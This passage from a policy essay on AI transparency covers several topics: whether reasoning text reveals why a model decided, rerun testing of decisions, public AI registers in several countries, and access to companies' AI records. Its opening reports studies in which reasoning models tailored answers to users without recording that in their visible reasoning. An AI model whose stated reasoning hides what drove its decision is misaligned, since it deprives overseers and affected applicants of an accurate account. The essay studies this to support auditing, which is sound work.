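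For agents, the most relevant evidence comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The models also received signs of the user's own views, such as emails or a profile, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When the same text came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely, by 8 to 77 points, to record in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer to the user.

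The housing agent gets inspection histories through tools, so its reasoning text may be least complete where the applicant most needs it. However, inspection histories are not political opinions, and the study didn't test anything like them. Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help, so an agency can't get complete reasons just by instructing a model to give them.

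Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, reported similar problems in 2026. They found many behaviors in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

Reasoning text is still useful. It contains claims that a reader can check, such as the date of an inspection. A mention of an unlawful factor is a strong lead but not proof, because a model can mention a factor and then set it aside. In the loan test, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics and then called them irrelevant.

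### Running the case again with one fact changed

Changing one fact and running the case again is a better way to find out what produced a result. Karvonen and colleagues found that in 26 of 30 responses explaining a short program, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. The original names had caused most of the errors, even though they have no effect on what the program does.

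One rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The wording can change without changing the decision. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that technical variation between runs matters most when several next words are about equally likely, which suggests that it is most likely to affect decisions about borderline applicants.

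A model can rank the same people very differently each time it is run. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had two small models rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability, using real questionnaires, and ran each model twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of the variation may be due to the method, which compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, chosen at random, and newer models may well be more consistent. An agency should still measure how much its own system's rankings vary before it tells anyone their exact rank.

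In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend also counting contradictions within a run, where a model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Of the three models they tested, the one with the fewest contradictions did not have the most stable rankings between runs. Neither measure reveals a bias that a model applies consistently, so an auditor also needs to test the model with changed inputs.

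Suppose the housing agency gave grants to everyone who scored at least 70, and the applicant scored 64. An auditor runs three versions of her application 50 times each and keeps the cutoff at 70. (The results are invented.)

| Version of her application | Runs that reached 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with the wrong building's inspection history | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| With the right building's inspection history | 41 of 50 | 82% |
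| With the wrong building, but two children in the household | 7 of 50 | 14% |

Correcting the inspection history raises her chance by 74 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so she very probably lost the grant because of the mix-up. The unchanged version also succeeded 4 times, so she could have won on another day with the same file.

Adding two children raises her chance by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 12, so the increase could easily be luck. The agency would want to know whether the agent favored households with children, as it was told to. Running each version 500 times would shrink the margin to about 4 points.

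These runs don't show how the system treats other people. To check whether it favors formal writing, the auditor could prepare a formal and a plain version of each of the 600 applications and score each version once. Suppose 540 applicants get the same result both ways, 42 reach the cutoff only with the formal version, and 18 only with the plain one. The formal versions would then succeed 24 more times, a difference of 4 percentage points. If tone made no difference, the 60 changed results would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The test can detect this effect even if none of the justifications mentions tone.

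*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared how several models summarized male and female versions of 617 care notes from a London council. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between the sexes. Gemma's summaries described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often, which could affect who gets care.

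Such tests find only the influences that somebody thought to test, and it is hard to change just one thing at a time. Rewriting an application in a more formal style, for example, might also make its description of the leak clearer. Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42% of their candidate attributes after a quality check for such problems. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, which typically tried 5 to 15 changes, though long agent runs would cost more.

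Access laws generally don't oblige an agency to rerun a case, so the testing will usually be done by an auditor, a court's expert or the agency itself. The results are easier to publish than the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that error rates and outcomes by group can be made public without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system. If disparities are large, they would presume that the decision-maker must disclose more unless it can justify the disparities.

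The results are also easier to use. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency should give people something they can act on, and that technical disclosures often don't. The applicant can use "82% with the right building" in an appeal more easily than 6,000 words of log.

### What the agency has to record

An auditor can only do this if the agency kept:

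- the exact model version and the date of the run
- the settings, such as temperature and any random seed
- the full system instructions and the prompt
- everything the agent read, including what each database returned that day
- the version of the agent's own software and the tools it could use
- the original outputs

A single line of instructions can change a model's output. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model invented a file name because its system instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. The database results matter because the city may have inspected the building again since the decision, and a new query would then return results the agent never received.

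The original outputs let the auditor check that the setup still behaves as it did. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that vendors change commercial models without announcing it, and that neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees the same answer. The auditor should therefore rerun the original case before changing anything in it. If an application that scored 64 in March now scores around 80 every time, she is probably testing a different system from the one that produced the original score.

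When the vendor retires the model, nobody outside the company can run the test. The log still shows what the agent did and what reasons it gave, but outsiders can only guess what produced the result. Testing the successor is a poor substitute because models differ so much, as Llama 3 and Gemma did on the same care notes. An agency can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy. If it uses a commercial model, it should run the most obvious tests, such as those for tone, language and family size, while the model is available and file the results with the decisions. It can't anticipate every complaint.

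### The comparison with human officials

People who favor AI decisions can fairly object that officials' stated reasons are unreliable too. The letters that ended the humanities grants, for example, never mentioned ChatGPT. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that the official vulnerability scores barely predicted which families and young people received intensive housing help. Housing availability explains some of that, but caseworkers did not simply follow the scores.

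A caseworker's memo and an AI agent's justification are comparable as far as their stated reasons go. Both can leave out what mattered to the decision, and a reader can check both for false facts and unlawful criteria. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI system only because its reasoning text may be incomplete.

Officials and models differ in other ways, some of which favor the official. A lawyer can question her under oath, as lawyers questioned Justin Fox about his ChatGPT prompt, and she can be punished for lying. A model asked to explain its decision just generates another explanation. Officials also differ from one another. In an earlier experiment that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 people chose between homeless households, and some favored those at greater risk while others favored those more likely to stay housed. A single model applies the same quirks to all 600 applicants,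 and to applicants in every other city that buys it.

An agency can rerun a model on the same file with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. It can't retest an official this way, because she remembers the case and knows why people are asking. Researchers can send matched applications to her office, but that tests the office's habits and not her decision about one applicant. It is therefore fair to demand rerun evidence from an agency that uses AI, even though nobody could demand it of a caseworker. If the agency has lost the inputs or the vendor has withdrawn the model, the applicant is worse off than she would have been with a caseworker, whom her lawyer could have questioned.

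## Registers and other publication without a request

The applicant who came 212th can ask for her log, or have an auditor test the ranking, only if she knows that an AI agent ranked her. Even someone who suspects that an agency uses AI may not know the system's name or which office runs it, and will struggle to describe the records well enough for an employee to find them.

Proactive publication, meaning publication without a request, is supposed to solve this problem. For AI, it usually takes the form of a register, a public list of the systems that government bodies use, with a short description of each.

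### The American inventory

US federal agencies have a legal duty to publish their AI uses. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 and a White House budget office memo as requiring the Fed to publish a list at least once a year. The budget office also instructs agencies on what to report, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

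The latest combined inventory, which the budget office published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Of these, 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot. The rest include planned uses and, according to FedScoop, uses that agencies had already retired (roughly 9% of the total).

Global Government Forum reports that the number of AI uses listed by agencies grew 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports 69%. The first rate implies a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second about 2,140, so agencies probably added uses after the first count.

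The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and, according to Brookings, AI that DOGE deployed. Searching it would therefore not have revealed the ChatGPT prompt used in canceling the humanities grants.

An entry can be very short. The summary table in the National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* has 14 entries, each with a name, a description, a status and the technique used. Most descriptions are about what the agency hopes to gain, such as higher productivity. Brookings also found that agencies report inconsistently and some entries lack the identification numbers needed to follow a system from year to year.

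### Britain's transparency records

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool, explaining how and why they use it. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A minister's own questions to ChatGPT would probably not need a record, and Peter Kyle's became public only through an access request.

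According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for other central bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, including local councils. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

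The duty is government policy, not a statute, and it took time to have much effect. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt it, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will immediately submit their records. There were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

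The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March. It met that target, and the total reached 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tool adopted after March. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a private compilation, gives the latest count as 136 records from 73 bodies.

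America's list of 3,611 AI uses includes email assistants and plans for future pilots, most of which the British standard would not cover. Comparing it with Britain's 136 records therefore doesn't show which government uses more AI or is more open about it.

### The Dutch register

The Dutch register contained 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organizations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The register covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritize new care providers. It gives the program's status, its category ("impactful algorithms") and the type of impact assessment the inspectorate carried out.

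Registration is largely voluntary, so coverage is uneven. Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht has joined but published none and Amstelveen has not joined.

Parliament asked whether registration should become a legal duty. In September 2025 the responsible state secretary, van Marum, replied that it was too early for that (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and asked the government's audit service to test the register's quality and completeness. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

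The Dutch data protection authority disagrees. According to Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector*, it argues that only a selection of algorithms is public because registration is barely compulsory, and it wants the government to prioritise a legal duty to register them.

The evidence mostly supports the authority. An earlier investigation by the Dutch Court of Audit found only 5% of 433 government AI systems in the register, according to Tweakers' *Rekenkamer*, although the 433 included experiments and systems no longer in use. The tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and had published 35 entries by mid-2025, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* described registrations as incomplete and purchased algorithms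 as a blind spot. This gap is unfortunate because trade secrecy is also most likely to protect purchased systems from information requests.

Even with a legal duty, someone would have to check the entries. Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP* reports that the data protection authority suspects some organizations of registering AI systems as ordinary algorithms, for which the rules are less strict. Joost van der Burgt, who leads the authority's AI supervision, says this may be unintentional. Van Marum's audits would therefore still be useful under a legal duty, and they would have more force because an auditor could report a missing entry as a breach of the law.

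### France's duty to publish the rules

French law requires public bodies to publish online the rules that define their main algorithms, not just a description of them, if individual decisions are based on those algorithms. This duty is in Article L312-1-3 of the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration and dates from the Digital Republic Act of 2016. It doesn't apply to bodies with fewer than 50 staff or to protected secrets, such as those of national defense. Each body publishes its own rules, and the law doesn't create a central register, so there is no official total to compare with the Dutch or British ones.

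If the housing agency were French and large enough, it would have to publish that its ranking favors households with children. A tenants' group could then object to that policy before anyone had lost a grant. The duty works better for a program like BOSCO than for a language model, because the agency could publish little more about the model than the instructions it gives it.

### What the entries in Canada's register contain

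Canada published its first register of federal AI uses in November 2025 as part of the government's AI strategy. The responsible minister called the register an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). A separate 2019 directive requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them.

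Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 systems in the register. They counted the answers in its fixed fields, such as the intended users, the developer and whether a system uses personal data. They then coded the written descriptions by hand to see how agencies presented uncertainty, staff training and human judgment.

The register's fixed fields are fairly informative. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. About 44% are still in development and 39% are in production. Outside vendors developed 38%, including 46 systems from Microsoft. A border agency tool that flags high-risk travelers and goods uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

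The descriptions leave out much of what an affected person would want to know. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify the data. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognize errors, and many do not mention any risk or limitation. The entry for the border tool barely describes what an officer does with a flag, so a traveler can't tell whether it leads to a search or is only one of many things the officer considers. Few entries come with a completed impact assessment.

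The register also has gaps, covering only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear by name, although critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues do not know whether the government left it out or listed it under another name.

They conclude that such a register risks creating the appearance of accountability, or "visibility without contestability". The criticism is strongest on the selection of systems. A reader who finds 409 systems may assume that the list is complete and stop looking, which would leave her worse informed about Chinook than she would be without a register. The criticism is weaker on training and human judgment, because an agency may train its staff well without mentioning it in a register, and the study looked only at the entries.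 One author did the initial coding and the group settled disagreements by discussion, so another team might have classified some descriptions differently.

The Canadian government plans a second version of the register by the end of 2026. The *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on how models were trained, how agencies check quality and bias, and what privacy measures they take. This would fill several of the gaps but not the most basic one, which is that an agency can leave a system out of the register.

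### How many countries require disclosure

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that 18% of the 135 countries they assessed, or about 24, require disclosure of government AI systems. This was the lowest figure for any of their 17 policy indicators. The highest was for rules on AI transparency in general, which 58% of countries had in some form. They explain this by saying that governments treat AI as something to regulate in the market rather than something they must account for in their own work.

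Researchers in each country used public documents to complete a standard survey covering November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers. The 18% figure measures only whether a country has a framework that requires disclosure, not whether agencies comply or how good their entries are.

It may also overstate how many countries have a firm duty to publish. Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands as a notable example for its open government law and its register, but van Marum declined to make registration compulsory in the last month their survey covered. Colombia's duty is clearer. A September 2025 directive requires its public bodies to publish at least the purpose, data and developer of their algorithmic systems, and has provisions on access to the source code or a meaningful explanation.

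### Why a thin entry can still help

Defenders of registers can reply that an entry can be useful without explaining the system. If it gives the system's name, its purpose and the office that runs it, a requester can ask for the rest. Some of the entries described above would support quite precise requests.

| What the entry reveals | What a requester could ask for |
|---|---|
| The US National Archives is comparing two AI tools that find and black out personal information | The test results for both tools, including how often each blacked out too much |
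| The Dutch health inspectorate uses a decision tree to prioritize new care providers | The decision tree and the impact assessment |
| Canada's border agency uses 28 banks of personal data to flag travelers and goods | The instructions to officers on how to treat a flag |

Without the first entry, hardly anyone outside the Archives would know about the comparison. Its results could supply some of the missing evidence on how well AI redaction works. An exemption might still cover part of what a requester asks for, and probably would in the border agency's case, but the agency would have to justify the refusal.

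This reply works only if the entry is accurate enough for readers to know what to ask. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory describes its FOIA tagging program as a "knowledge retrieval system", and someone reading that would be unlikely to ask how often the program misses a document.

The reply does not help with systems that are missing from an inventory. Access requests can reveal AI use that no inventory lists. In Washington State, they produced the ChatGPT logs from cities, which the federal inventory does not cover. Das and colleagues note that earlier research in Canada used freedom-of-information requests to investigate the government's use of big data and found that algorithmic systems were often hard to trace.

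Requesters could look for gaps more systematically by asking an agency for its software contracts and comparing them with the register. This would be most useful for purchased systems like those the Dutch register tends to miss, because a purchase usually leaves an invoice even if nobody has written a description of the system. It would not reveal an employee's use of a free chatbot, and may not reveal an AI feature that a vendor adds to software the agency already owns.

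### Systems and individual decisions

Even a complete and accurate register describes systems, not the individual decisions that officials make with them. The housing agency's entry could give the vendor's name, the databases the agent consults, the ranking instructions and the official's role in approving the list. The applicant who came 212th would learn that an AI agent had ranked her, but not that the agent had looked up the wrong building. She would learn how often the official overrules the ranking only if the agency chose to report it. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the entry may not even describe the system that ranked her.

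The EU's database of moderation decisions records individual decisions, but few governments would want to publish an entry for every grant or benefit, and many applicants would not want them to. French law has a more modest way of linking the system to the individual case. Under Article L311-3-1 of the same code, the notice of a decision based on an algorithm must mention that fact, and the person concerned can ask for the algorithm's rules and the main features of its application. Under the implementing rules, this information includes the data processed and their source. In France, the applicant could ask which inspection history the agent had used, and she would see at once that it was for a different building.

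## Access to major economic decisions made by companies

Suppose the applicant who came 212th gives up on the city's grant and asks a bank for a loan to repair her roof. The bank's AI agent reads her payslips and credit history and turns her down. She can't send the bank a freedom-of-information request, because access laws seldom cover private companies. Registers of government AI don't list the bank's software either.

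The company decisions that matter most to the public are those about lending, pricing, trading, hiring, and large investments, such as whether to build a factory or to train and release a powerful AI model. A bank that uses the same model to assess all its customers could deny credit to a whole neighborhood without anyone at the bank intending it.

Outsiders usually learn about companies' major economic decisions in two steps. First, a company gives information to a regulator, because a law requires it or the regulator demands it. The regulator then publishes some of it or, as a public body, releases it on request. Sometimes the information becomes public through a court case instead. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the complaint quoted internal company documents that tenants could not have obtained by request.

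| Decision | Regulator most likely to ask | High-risk under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to individuals | Bank supervisor | Yes, if the system judges creditworthiness |
| Pricing | Competition or consumer authority | Only for life and health insurance |
| Trading | Securities or futures regulator | No |
| Hiring | Labor or equality authority | Yes |
| Large allocations of capital | Often nobody, unless the deal needs approval | No |

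### From company to regulator under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The company that makes a system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the other documents that financial law requires. The maker must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

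Except for some biometric systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain. It requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The bank could therefore log that its agent opened the applicant's credit file and returned a refusal, but leave out the reasoning text. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The applicant might complain within that time, but it could take years for anyone to notice that the bank refuses too many people from her district.

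Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, regulators can inspect a high-risk AI system's documentation and data, remotely where appropriate, and its source code as a last resort. For a bank, the regulator is normally its financial supervisor. Each year, regulators must also report anything they find that might matter for competition law to the European Commission and national competition authorities.

None of this helps the applicant yet, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules for uses such as lending and hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments took effect in late July, days before the lending and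 hiring rules were due to apply. A system already in use when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank that starts using a system before then may avoid them for years.

The Commission's powers over the makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. If a company does not answer its questions adequately, the Commission can evaluate the model, either itself or through outside experts, and demand access to the model or its source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern only the model and its maker, so the Commission could learn how OpenAI tested a model without learning anything about a bank that used it to refuse a loan.

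### Regulation AT

American regulators tried to gain greater access to trading firms' software and failed. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required certain firms to store their trading programs' source code and a history of changes to it. Staff of the CFTC or the Justice Department could then have inspected the code on request, as they could a firm's other business records.

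Firms objected mainly that the proposal let CFTC staff obtain their code without a subpoena. Staff need authority from the commissioners to issue a subpoena, and the firm can fight it in court. The firms said that their code was their most valuable property and that anyone who stole it from a government computer could copy their strategies or trade against them. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo argued that the proposal denied the code's owners due process.

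A revised version of the proposal in 2016 would have required the commissioners to approve each demand for code and would have applied only to firms that traded large volumes. Giancarlo dissented because the CFTC could still have obtained the code without a subpoena. He became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 under his successor. It adopted principles that require exchanges to guard against disruptions from electronic trading but give the CFTC no special access to code.

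The firms had good reason to fear that their code would be stolen. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) admitted that hackers had broken into its database of company filings and might have traded on what they found. Requiring a subpoena does little to prevent theft, since the code still ends up on the same government computers, but it does limit how often staff can demand code and on what grounds.

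The CFTC can still subpoena source code, so losing the requirement that firms store it mattered more than losing the inspections. If a program disrupts the market in March and the CFTC subpoenas its code in September, the firm may have rewritten the program twice by then and kept no copy of the original. The CFTC could have met most of the objections by dropping the inspections and keeping the storage requirement.

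European law lets authorities require a trading firm to describe its strategies, the limits it sets for its trading programs, and its risk controls. If a trading system is built on a machine-learning model, this description may be more useful than the code. The authority has to trust that the description is accurate, though it can compare it with the orders the firm sent. American regulators could make the same comparison using the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders but not why a program placed them.

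### From regulator to public

The law often forbids regulators to share the information they obtain. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete that data when they no longer need it. Deleting data is good for security, but a journalist who asks about a closed investigation may find that the evidence is gone.

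FOIA's exemption for bank examinations covers reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. Courts read it broadly and have applied it even to closed banks. A bank generally can't publish its own examination report either, because regulators treat the report as their property. For companies outside finance, the *Argus Leader* decision lets agencies withhold most of what a company keeps private. In Britain, it is a crime for financial regulators to disclose confidential information they receive in their work, unless the law permits the disclosure.

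The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 exempted from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) much of what the SEC collected in its examinations of financial firms. After an outcry, Congress repealed that clause in October, but made clear that the SEC could use FOIA's existing exemption for bank examinations.

Ewald Baumeister, who had lost money in a fraudulent investment firm, asked Germany's financial regulator for its file on the firm. In *Baumeister* (2018), the EU Court of Justice held that information in a supervisory file is confidential only if it is not public and its release would probably harm the company, another party or the supervision system. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless someone shows that they are still commercially essential. A five-year wait would be long for a loan applicant, but the information could still be useful to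 a historian or legislator.

In *Reserve Bank of India v. Jayantilal N. Mistry* (2015), India's Supreme Court ruled that the central bank had to release its bank inspection reports. The central bank had refused, arguing that banks had supplied the information in trust. The Court held that the central bank owed its duty to the public, not to the banks it inspected. Several banks later asked the Court to reconsider.

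### Safety reports on frontier AI in California

The decision to release or use a very powerful AI model can affect far more people than a loan decision. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

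The public cannot request most of what the state receives. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use, and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. The state does not have to show that releasing a particular report would cause harm. The legislature reasoned that disclosure might endanger the public or interfere with incident response.

The exclusion makes sense for a report describing a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But it has no end date, so a report from 2026 about a flaw repaired the same month would still be exempt in 2036. It also treats the bare fact that a company had four incidents in a year like a dangerous technical detail. New York's general exemption for business information is narrower. It covers trade secrets and company submissions whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, and embarrassment alone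 would not meet that test.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, combined summary of incidents each year. This is sensible, but so few companies are large enough to have to report that the Office may have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them. The safety frameworks are more useful to outsiders. A developer may black out trade secrets in them, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

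### The suit over the review of frontier models

Since June 2026, the US government has also had a say in when companies release their most advanced models. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials drew up a framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before release. "Trusted partners" may then use a model before everyone else. The order rules out any licensing requirement, but Mondaq notes that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice.

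Events that month support this. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had to disable both models worldwide. It then negotiated privately with the department for 18 days. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after its own discussions with the administration. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably volunteer.

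The administration finished its framework for testing AI models by early August and won't publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies attended the White House meeting on the framework, and that those who joined agreed to it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because the company's chief executive said so. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the government's AI testing center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, which would deprive the public of another source of information.

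Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that information about the framework becomes outdated within weeks because each new model is subject to rules that outsiders cannot see. Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and to produce them, with an index of anything withheld, by the end of the month.

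The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index.

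| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Classified information, a secrecy rule in another law, and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | Classified information, a secrecy rule in another law, and confidential business information |

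The government's case is weakest for the framework. A finished document that several companies have seen and accepted is hard to describe as internal advice. The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Rules that the government itself wrote do not obviously fit that description.

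The claim of classification could still succeed. But on 3 August, four days before the request, a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Protect Democracy takes this to mean that the framework was not classified, though the official may have been speaking loosely. If Protect Democracy is right, officials classified the framework after the request, which they may do only document by document under a senior official's direction. That is easy to do for seven pages, but a judge may want to know what changed. The White House has also argued that security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That would justify blacking out a test threshold but not the rules on how a company takes part.

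The case for withholding the draft order is much stronger, because it predates the final order and includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers. But it is also the record that the government cites as covering the program's legal authority, so the agencies have listed no final document that says which law authorizes the program.

The messages about trusted partners are a mixed case. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists, a standard example of private business information. But the government itself decided which customers to clear for early access. It could release the number of partners, or the kinds of organization, without naming anyone's customers. Early access is valuable, and without this information nobody can check whether the government grants it fairly.

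The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

In this case the regulated companies know the rules, while the public and much of Congress do not. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that legislators need the framework now because they are working on their own rules for frontier AI. That seems right, and they can use the framework without seeing any company's test results. Regulators rarely have good reasons to keep the questions they ask companies secret, though they may have good reasons to withhold the answers.

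### Rights to records that companies hold

A few countries let people request information directly from companies instead of going through a regulator. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to information held by a private person or company if they need it to exercise or protect a right. Under the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000, the requester names the right and explains why she needs the record. The company normally has 30 days to answer. It can refuse in order to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, but it must disclose evidence of serious lawbreaking or an imminent danger to the public if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm from disclosure.

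Access depends largely on what counts as needing a record. In *Unitas Hospital v. Van Wyk* (2006), a widow wanted a private hospital's internal report on nursing to help her decide whether to sue over her husband's death. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal refused her request because the majority did not want the act to become a routine way of collecting evidence before a lawsuit. But in 2014 the same court ordered the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to give a local environmental group its plan for dealing with pollution at an old plant, since the group was protecting the right to a healthy environment.

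If the roof applicant's bank were South African, she could rely on her right to equality and ask for the log of her own case. Her request would be stronger with some sign of discrimination, such as a neighbor with the same income who got a loan. Without such a sign, the bank could say that she was only curious. She would also find it much harder to know that there was something to ask about than ArcelorMittal's neighbors did, since they could smell the steel plant.

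Other access laws cover companies that do public work. Scotland has extended its law to the operators of private prisons. English water companies must answer requests for environmental information because they have special legal powers, such as compulsory purchase of land. Florida's public-records law covers businesses acting on behalf of a public agency, so a vendor that ranked grant applications for the housing agency might have to answer requests itself, which would help with logs that never leave its servers. But none of these laws would cover a bank that lends its own money, because it is not doing public work.

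India's access law defines information to include anything about a private body that a public authority can obtain under another law. A citizen can therefore request information that a regulator has the power to collect, even if the regulator has not collected it. American requesters can't do this under *Forsham*.

A person may also have rights against the company that don't come from access laws. An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons on request, and EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. These rights are the most useful to the applicant, but they don't entitle her or anyone else to know how the lender treats its other customers.

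### Making companies publish

A law can also require companies to publish information themselves, which removes the regulator's discretion. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish general summaries of the data they trained their models on. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued at the end of 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for training models. The company also argues that consumers care about how well a product works, not about its training data.

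In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summaries to the ingredient list on a food label and point out that the law does not require disclosure of source code or weights. (Rashkovich's organization filed a brief against the company.) They seem to have the better argument on trade secrets, because a general description would be of little use to competitors.

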